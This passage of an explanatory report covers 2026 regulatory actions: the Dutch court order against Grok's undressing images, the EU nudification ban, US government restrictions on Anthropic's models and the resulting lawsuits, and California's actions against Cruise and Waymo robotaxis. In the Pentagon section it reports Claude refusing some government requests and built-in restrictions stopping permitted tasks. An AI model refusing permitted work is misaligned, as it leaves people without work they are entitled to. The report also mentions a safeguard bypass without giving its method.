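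Offlimits only had to raise reasonable doubt about the safeguards. The companies then had to show that the safeguards worked, and they failed to do so. The ban on undressing people rested on the GDPR, because Grok processes personal data when it alters a real person's photograph. That argument does not cover images of invented children, so the judge relied on Dutch tort law for child sexual abuse material.

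On 26 March 2026, 50 days after the first letter, the court issued an interim order with different terms for each company:

- xAI must not generate or distribute images that partly or wholly undress people living in the Netherlands without their explicit consent. It must also not produce or distribute child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands.
- X's American company must not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking the ban on undressing.
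- X's Irish company must not offer Grok on X while xAI is breaking either ban.

Each company also had to confirm in writing how it had complied, within ten working days of receiving the judgment, according to Jahangir.

The order is a restriction, since Grok can still do everything else. But if xAI breaks the bans, the two X companies must remove Grok from the platform without another ruling. UK law gave Ofcom no such automatic measure against the suicide forum.

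Any company that disobeys owes €100,000 a day. Many reports, including The Record's *Dutch court threatens xAI with fines over Grok's nonconsensual nude images*, gave a cap of €10 million. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) noted that the judgment sets that cap separately for each of the three companies, so together they could owe up to €30 million. Each would reach its limit after 100 days, and Offlimits would then presumably have to return to court for a higher penalty.

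#### Reach beyond the Netherlands

The ban on undressing protects people who live in the Netherlands, wherever the user is. Offlimits (2026) argued that the ban applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The court did not order a worldwide ban, but xAI would find it hard to comply without one. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the US directive on foreign nationals.

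The court accepted jurisdiction over only part of the case against X's American company, which does not serve Dutch users. It held that an image of a Dutch resident causes harm in the Netherlands even if it circulates only abroad, so the company must obey the ban on undressing images. It declined jurisdiction over pictures of fictional children distributed outside the country because it found no such connection to the Netherlands.

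There appear to be no public reports of an appeal or penalty up to early December 2026. This could mean that xAI fixed the problem, or only that nobody has proved a breach. The judgment contains no end date. If the order was still in force on 5 December, it had lasted 254 days, far longer than the three national blocks, but it restricts much less.

### Investigations without a decision

Ofcom opened its case on 12 January, a day after Malaysia's block. On 14 October, it reported that it was still gathering evidence on whether X had protected people in the UK from illegal content. It had narrowed the case to that question to move faster. Before it can decide, it must find reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, issue a provisional notice and consider X's response. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, for a breach, and in the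 most serious cases it can ask a court to restrict the service.

The European Commission began its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission is examining whether X did this properly before it introduced Grok's features in the EU. X had published three annual risk reports, and according to Vergnolle, who studied them, none assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. The investigation had produced no outcome by 3 December, 311 days after it opened. Vergnolle noted that the US government was pressing the EU to enforce the DSA less strictly.

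Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a third investigation in February, under the GDPR. In the United States, the city of Baltimore and three teenagers in Tennessee filed civil suits in March.

The difference in speed comes largely from what each body had to establish. The Southeast Asian governments could block Grok before asking for evidence that it was safe. The Dutch judge needed enough doubt to justify a temporary order about particular images. Ofcom and the Commission have to decide whether X's whole risk-management system met its legal duties, and X has strong reason to challenge their decisions. Their fines could also far exceed the €30 million at stake in Amsterdam. The Dutch had an enforceable ban from March 2026, but X users in Britain and most of the EU spent the year relying on safeguards that xAI had chosen itself.

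### The EU ban on undressing tools

The scandal also changed EU law. On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament called for a ban on AI apps that undress people, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (2026). The EU was already amending its AI Act to simplify it, and added the ban to that package. Parliament backed it by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March, the day of the Dutch judgment, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The amendments entered into force on 27 July but gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply.

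Besides limiting the supply of such systems, the ban forbids people and organisations from using a system to make the images, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* explains. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of suitable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

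For Grok, the AI Act's most important requirement is to have adequate safeguards, which is less strict than the Dutch order. The Amsterdam court banned the images themselves, so one picture of an undressed Dutch resident is a breach, however good the filters are. Under the Act, a company with adequate safeguards can comply even if a determined user occasionally gets past them. xAI argued unsuccessfully in Amsterdam that no system can be perfect, but that argument would help it somewhat under the Act.

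The EU ban may also cover fewer kinds of image than the Dutch order, which includes images of people who are only partly undressed. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the ban's text, which refers to realistic material showing an identifiable person's "intimate parts" or sexually explicit activities. On a plain reading, that leaves out many of the bikini pictures that made up much of the January surge. The separate ban on child sexual abuse material applies whether or not the child is identifiable.

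Vergnolle questioned whether the EU needed a new prohibition or should have enforced its existing laws. The Dutch case supports that criticism, since Offlimits won using the GDPR and ordinary civil law eight months before the ban applied. But the case protected only people living in one country, and only because a foundation was willing to sue. The new ban covers the whole EU, and a regulator applying it can check whether a system has adequate safeguards without first reviewing how a platform manages all its risks.

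The Commission has not yet settled how it will interpret the ban. It published draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect and is accepting comments on them until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

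## US government orders against Anthropic's models in 2026

The US government twice restricted Anthropic's products in 2026. In March the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, excluded Anthropic's Claude models from its systems. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two new Claude models, and Anthropic suspended access to them for all users. Officials cited national security both times. The June suspension ended after 19 days, but the March exclusion was still in force in December.

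### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners for defending computer systems.

The Commerce Department's order came three days later, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cited a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted. If officials made that request before 12 June, they tried persuasion before issuing the order.

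Anthropic could not apply the order to foreign nationals alone, because it had no quick way to check citizenship. Blocking users by location would not have helped, since the order covered a foreign student in Boston but not an American in Berlin. Many people also used the models through their employer's software, as Greenberg Traurig pointed out, so Anthropic would have needed every business customer to check its employees' citizenship and block the foreign nationals.

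A short list of known customers was easier to manage than the general public. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Bove. The public did not get Fable 5 until 1 July, the day after the controls ended.

#### What Anthropic changed and promised

Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the technique described in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users get a notice and the older model Opus 4.8 answers instead.

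Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot judge how much less useful the fix made the model. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's filters at launch to block many requests that were probably harmless, because a wide margin makes it less likely that a dangerous one gets through.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they could test both before release.
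- It would quickly investigate serious bypasses and patterns of misuse and tell the government about them.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary security standard.

Some of these commitments extended testing that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic presented the commitments as its own and set no deadlines or penalties, which makes them much looser than Italy's nine conditions for ChatGPT. It did not describe them as a condition for lifting the controls, though the timing suggests they helped.

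#### How serious the finding was

Anthropic considered the finding minor because weaker models, including competitors', could produce the same results. It also said that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had an interest in making both claims.

The Commerce Department explained itself in much less detail. According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic complained when the order arrived that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The administration said it feared that hostile actors could get past the safeguards and misuse the models. After the controls ended, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, a term that does not specify a test others could repeat.

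These positions are partly compatible, because Anthropic was judging what one bypass had exposed, while officials may have been worried about what the next one would expose. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that probably no model can be made fully resistant to bypasses. A filter aimed at one technique does little to reduce the risk from others. Either the government came to accept Anthropic's lower estimate of the risk, or it counted on the promised cooperation to catch later problems.

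The two sides had no agreed way to rate a bypass, which was part of the difficulty. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much more a bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would need and how easily others could find the method. A government using such a scale could announce in advance what score would justify stopping a model.

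### The contract dispute with the Pentagon

The earlier restriction arose from a disagreement about what the military could use Claude for. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the model since 2024, and from March 2025 they had a dedicated version, Claude Gov. The agencies' terms of use were more permissive than the public's and allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could select a target and launch a strike by itself.

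The department accepted these limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million in July 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

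Anthropic objected partly on technical grounds, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

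The department held that elected leaders and the military, not a supplier, should decide which lawful operations to carry out. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later said the company's leaders had told him at a meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. A commander could reasonably object to this arrangement, even if exceptions were rare.

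On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5pm on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

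### The orders of February and March

At 3:47pm on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI's own agreement with the Defense Department followed within hours and fuelled the QuitGPT boycott.

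Hegseth made two formal designations, both dated 3 March, under separate laws that allow procurement exclusions. The laws were section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice of both designations on 4 March.

| Order | What it restricted | Began | What happened to it | Days in effect |
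|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | Use of Anthropic's products by all federal agencies | 27 February | California court blocked it on 26 March | 27 |
| Hegseth's post | Any business between Anthropic and military contractors | 27 February | California court blocked it on 26 March | 27 |
| Section 3252 designation | Anthropic's supplies for the department's national security systems | 4 March | California court blocked it on 26 March and ruled it unlawful on 27 August | 22 |
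| Section 4713 designation | Claude in the department's information systems, directly or through contractors | 4 March | Appeals court upheld it on 25 September | At least 276 by 5 December |

The department's chief information officer then told its branches to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates this memorandum to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives 6 March, so the deadline was 1 or 2 September. The department expected Anthropic to keep serving it in the meantime. Anthropic told the appeals court that this expectation contradicted the ban on contractors using its products, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

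Civilian agencies acted faster than the military. The General Services Administration, which buys for the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform the same day. The Treasury removed them by the end of the following week, and the agency in charge of nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures would affect them. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

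The formal designations were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Government lawyers said that the section 3252 designation let contractors use Claude in work for other customers. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The lawyers also conceded that no law supported the post's ban on all commercial dealings. But Hegseth never withdrew the post, and many contractors had already begun to reconsider their use of Claude.

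### Why one designation fell and the other survived

Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. By law, challenges under section 4713 go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and no other court can hear them. Anthropic challenged the section 3252 designation and the two social media orders in a federal district court in California.

The laws resemble each other, but their definitions of a supply chain risk differ in ways that mattered.

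| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | The same first two acts, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier before the decision | Not in the statute | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
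| Final ruling so far | Unlawful | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252. Congress had passed the law in 2010 to protect military systems from hidden attacks, such as malicious code planted by a hostile supplier. Anthropic had openly refused a contract term, and Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by insisting on its terms.

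The department had also skipped steps that the law or its own rules required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but the records contained no discussion of any. The obvious alternative was to use normal procurement procedures to stop buying Claude, which Anthropic had offered to make easy. The rules also called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic.

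Lin concluded that the official reasons were a pretext. Michael's four-page assessment was dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. On 4 March Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage. In the assessment, Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Lin took this as direct evidence that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Lin also concluded that the government had violated due process, because it gave Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand and showed no urgency that would excuse this.

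#### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

Because section 4713 covers "any person", the majority did not need to treat Anthropic as an enemy. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Associated Press' *U.S. Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and the department could reasonably fear that the company would redesign the model to refuse work the department considered necessary and allowed by contract. On this reading, a safety measure can count as manipulation of the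 product even if the company builds it in openly and for good reasons.

The majority relied on evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. It also relied on evidence of a dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

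The court also rejected the constitutional claims. It concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported more regulation of AI. It found that Anthropic received due process because the company got prompt notice and could contest the decision afterwards. Anthropic (2026) had told the court that it received the formal determination only on 19 March, 15 days after the first letter.

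#### The dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary, she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition of a supply chain risk. That would agree with the majority, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Henderson had already sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, where Katsas and Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are.

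The law's surrounding words give some support to a narrower reading. "Otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage and malicious functions, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones before it. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant to address. CCIA, a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a risk. The best argument for the majority is that Congress wrote "an adversary" in the older law and "any person" in the newer one, and presumably intended the difference.

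#### How far the courts disagree

The different wording explains the split over the definition. The D.C. majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because section 4713 does not require a bad motive. The courts also read some of the same events differently, which the wording does not explain.

The appeals court, for example, treated the military operation as a real dispute over what the contract allowed. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, nobody at the company tried to stop the operation, and Amodei confirmed before the designations that Anthropic had no objection.

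In California, the government relied on a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which Claude refused some requests. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin also found that the bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see what the military asked Claude to do.

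The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin reviewed a wider set of actions, including a presidential post that called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs", so the evidence of retaliation was stronger. But Lin also found the section 3252 designation retaliatory, and Hegseth had made the other designation on the same day in the same dispute. If one designation punished Anthropic's speech, the other probably did too, unless the contract dispute alone would have led to it. Lin thought the contract dispute alone would not have been enough, while the appeals court treated the refused contract term as the real reason.

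### The position in December

The section 4713 designation has remained in effect throughout. MeriTalk reported that in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it during the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active military conflict. The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in their work for the department. Other federal agencies may use Claude because Lin's ruling against the wider orders stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government was likely to appeal that ruling.

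Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely, even though they aren't required to. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to do so. A company with both military and civilian customers may find this cheaper than keeping Claude out of one part of its business.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive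 rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and full-court rehearings are rare. The court appears not to have ruled on the request by 5 December.

### Whether a technical fix explains the difference

The two orders may have lasted for different lengths of time because only the June problem had a technical fix. In June both sides wanted safeguards that worked, so a better filter benefited both. In March the department wanted Anthropic to drop two limits that Anthropic wanted to keep. Because those limits were in the contract, changing the software could not settle the dispute.

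In the California case, the department said it feared that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. But Anthropic cannot change or shut off a model once the military has installed it, and the department and its contractors test each new version before use. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a secretly corrupted update. The limits on Anthropic's access and the testing already addressed at least part of the department's stated fear, but they did not end the exclusion.

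Selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, before the public regained Fable 5, although Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and the new classifier was for Fable 5. The government must therefore have been willing, at least for Mythos 5, to rely on who the users were and not only on a classifier. If Anthropic is right that the original finding was minor, the classifier also removed little danger, and its main value may have been to give officials a reason to reverse their decision.

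The June suspension also put more pressure on the government than the Pentagon exclusion did. It cut off American companies and federal agencies as well as foreigners, and every day of it hurt businesses that had done nothing wrong. The exclusion fell mostly on Anthropic and its contractors, and the Pentagon could wait because it had other suppliers. Anthropic also had reason to settle quickly in June, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public and Bove noted that open hostility from the administration could interfere with the sale.

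Permitted uses may not have been the only obstacle to an agreement in March. Michael thought a contract was close on the day the designations arrived. Two days earlier, OpenAI had published clauses from its agreement with the same department that restricted domestic surveillance, one of Anthropic's two concerns. Lin inferred from the government's filings that accepting the terms on 27 February would not alone have spared Anthropic the measures, because officials said they would still have feared hidden changes to the model.

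Personal distrust may therefore have started the exclusion, but it does not fully explain why the exclusion has lasted. Relations improved over the spring and summer. In April, White House officials held talks with Amodei about an earlier Mythos model, and the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was starting to use it, according to news reports at the time. The department still kept defending the exclusion in court, which suggests it continued to care about the principle that no supplier may veto a lawful use, or about the power to exclude suppliers in general.

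The explanation works better if it is broadened to how much Anthropic had to concede. In June, Anthropic could give the government what it wanted with modest concessions, by accepting more false alarms and closer cooperation. Dropping the two limits would have been a much larger concession, which Anthropic told the California court would "contradict our deeply held values". Two cases involving one company are too few to separate the effect of this difference from the effect of how many customers each order affected.

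A victory for Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit would remove the legal bar, but the department might not resume using Claude. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier by ordinary means, and a D.C. Circuit ruling for Anthropic would probably do the same. By then the department may have spent a year or more building its systems around Anthropic's competitors.

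## Driverless cars in California: Cruise and Waymo

California has more control over driverless cars than the Pentagon has over Claude, because companies need the state's permits to operate them. The Pentagon can refuse to use Claude, but Anthropic may still sell it to other customers. California has used its permits against two robotaxi companies. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and Cruise never reopened its service. In November 2026 it barred the driverless cars of Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, from freeways but let them keep running on city streets.

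### Who licenses what

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the driving, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and "deployment", which means use by the public. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses paid rides and can suspend a company's permit if the company breaks its terms or endangers riders. Waymo needed approval from both agencies to expand to San Diego. CBS News reported that the DMV had approved a larger operating area but the commission had yet to do so.

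In August 2023 the commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour, although the city had asked it to set safety requirements first. When the DMV suspended Cruise less than three months later, the San Francisco City Attorney again urged the commission to reverse the expansion (*City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). By then Cruise could not use the commission's permission, because the suspension barred it from running driverless cars.

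The DMV normally has to warn a company before suspending or revoking its permit. The California Code of Regulations' *Suspension or Revocation of Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit* required 15 days' notice for testing permits, and the current rules require 30 days' notice for deployment permits. But the DMV can skip the notice on certain grounds, including misrepresentation of safety information and an "imminent hazard".

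In 2023 the DMV could formally only suspend a permit, revoke it or leave it unchanged. For anything milder than suspension, it had to ask the company to agree. That August, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed, so the cut counts as a requested pause. The DMV proposed powers to impose milder restrictions in its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), and the state approved the new rules on 28 April 2026. The rules let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, hours, weather conditions, area or type of road.

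California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also sets out how a company can respond. The company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The order stays in force in the meantime. To end a restriction, the company submits data on how it has fixed the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

| Permission | Agency | Cruise from 24 October 2023 | Waymo from 11 November 2026 |
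|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | DMV | Unaffected | Unaffected, including on freeways |
| Testing without a driver | DMV | Suspended | Barred from freeways |
| Deployment without a driver | DMV | Suspended | Barred from freeways |
| Paid driverless rides | Public Utilities Commission | Stopped | City streets only |

### The Cruise suspension

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian at Fifth and Market streets in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her serious injuries.

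Cruise met DMV officials the next day and showed them video of the collision. According to the DMV, the footage ended when the car first stopped, and officials learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to play the full video for several authorities, but that a poor internet connection had probably disrupted some showings. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators.

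The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It cited four legal grounds in its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Three concerned danger to the public, and the fourth was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* also lists Cruise's failure to disclose full details among the reasons. The suspension had no set term. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards reinstatement, but would approve an application only when Cruise had met the requirements "to the department's satisfaction".

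Two days later Cruise also paused its driverless cars in every other city, including Phoenix, Houston and Austin, saying it needed to rebuild public trust. No authority outside California had ordered the pause.

### How the suspension became an exit

Cruise began its return in April 2024, when human drivers started collecting map data in Phoenix. Its cars later drove themselves there and in Dallas and Houston with safety drivers on board. That autumn, Cruise sent a few human-driven cars back to the Bay Area. It had not reopened a driverless service to the public anywhere by 10 December 2024, when GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. The California suspension had then lasted 413 days. With no return planned, the suspension had become an open-ended withdrawal.

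GM attributed the decision to the time and money needed to expand the service and to growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise since 2016 and expected to save over $1 billion a year by merging the work with its development of driver assistance for ordinary cars. Such costs can end a robotaxi programme without regulatory action. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022, although no state had suspended it.

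But the competition that GM mentioned was partly a result of the suspension. Waymo kept its permits and went on adding riders and cities while Cruise paid engineers and earned almost nothing from passengers. An indefinite suspension costs the company money every month and costs the regulator very little. The penalties for how Cruise reported the collision were trivial by comparison. It paid about $2.1 million in total to the state commission, the federal road safety regulator and federal prosecutors. In November 2024, it admitted to the prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

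The loss of trust probably did more damage to Cruise than the collision alone would have. A company can show with software changes and tests that it has corrected a faulty pull-over manoeuvre, but it will find it much harder to prove that it will now be candid. Candour matters because the DMV relies heavily on companies' own data to judge whether a car is safe. Cruise's chief executive resigned within a month of the suspension, and in December 2023 the company dismissed nine other senior managers and cut about a quarter of its staff.

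The DMV's order applied only in California and still let Cruise test there with safety drivers. It closed Cruise's main market for an unknown period, which made an expensive business harder to justify, but it did not require GM to abandon that business. If Cruise had disclosed the dragging at the first meeting, the DMV might still have suspended it, though probably for a shorter time. An owner less worried about the cost might also have waited for the suspension to end.

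### Waymo's trouble with closed lanes

Waymo's cars began driving into freeway construction zones months before California acted. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes 13 such incidents that spring. Six happened in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards.

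Waymo restricted freeway driving after the April events until it had improved how its cars received information about closures. It paused freeway operations on 19 May, after the Bay Area events, and told reporters it expected to resume "soon", according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles by sending them new software. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, ranked those zones above other hazards and slowed cars that might be in one. Every affected car had the update by 29 June.

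According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that public freeway rides returned only on 29 July, in Phoenix, with California to follow. The first pause therefore lasted at least 71 days for the public.

The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three driverless Waymos entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and video of it spread widely online. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

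### The order of 11 November

The DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on freeways on 11 November, restricting both its deployment and its driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard" from repeated entries into construction zones where people were working, and said the latest had happened despite earlier corrective measures. The DMV could point to a six-month pattern even without the viral video, though the video may have added pressure.

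Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere else the same day. A spokesperson confirmed this in ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), adding that freeway testing continued with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The order covered the Bay Area and Los Angeles, while the pause in Phoenix, Miami and Austin was voluntary. Like Cruise, Waymo had good reason to go further than California required, because its cars run much the same software in every state.

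To return to California freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The DMV has not published a passing standard, such as a number of test miles without an entry, or a timetable.

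Waymo had not met that condition by the end of November. On 20 November it announced two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026), which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026) reported on 28 November that Waymo still had no final remedy for the freeway fault. No return had been reported by 5 December, which puts the restriction at 24 days or more.

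### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo often answers criticism with its crash record. It currently says its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, a figure Potter also cites. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the analysis covered more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

Waymo produces this comparison itself. It counts the crashes in which someone reported an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides that number by the miles its cars drove with no one at the wheel. It calculates the rate for human drivers from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the many crashes that police never hear about.

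That last step favours Waymo, but the company would still have an advantage without it. Waymo's earlier papers used a federal estimate that police records miss 32% of injury crashes. If the current analysis does the same, leaving out the adjustment would reduce the advantage from 82% to about 74%. A harder problem is that the comparison is with the average human driver, and that average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without modern safety equipment. The figure therefore doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober professional in a new car.

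The comparison is also of little use for judging the incidents that led to the order. Nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so none of them would count as an injury crash. A car travelling at speed among road workers is dangerous even if it misses them, and a service with a low injury rate over millions of miles can still have a rare fault that might one day kill several people. In a 2025 article in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo limited their version of the comparison to surface streets. Freeway driving was still a small and recent part of the service in 2026, so most of the miles behind the newer figure must also be city miles.

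### What the narrower order kept

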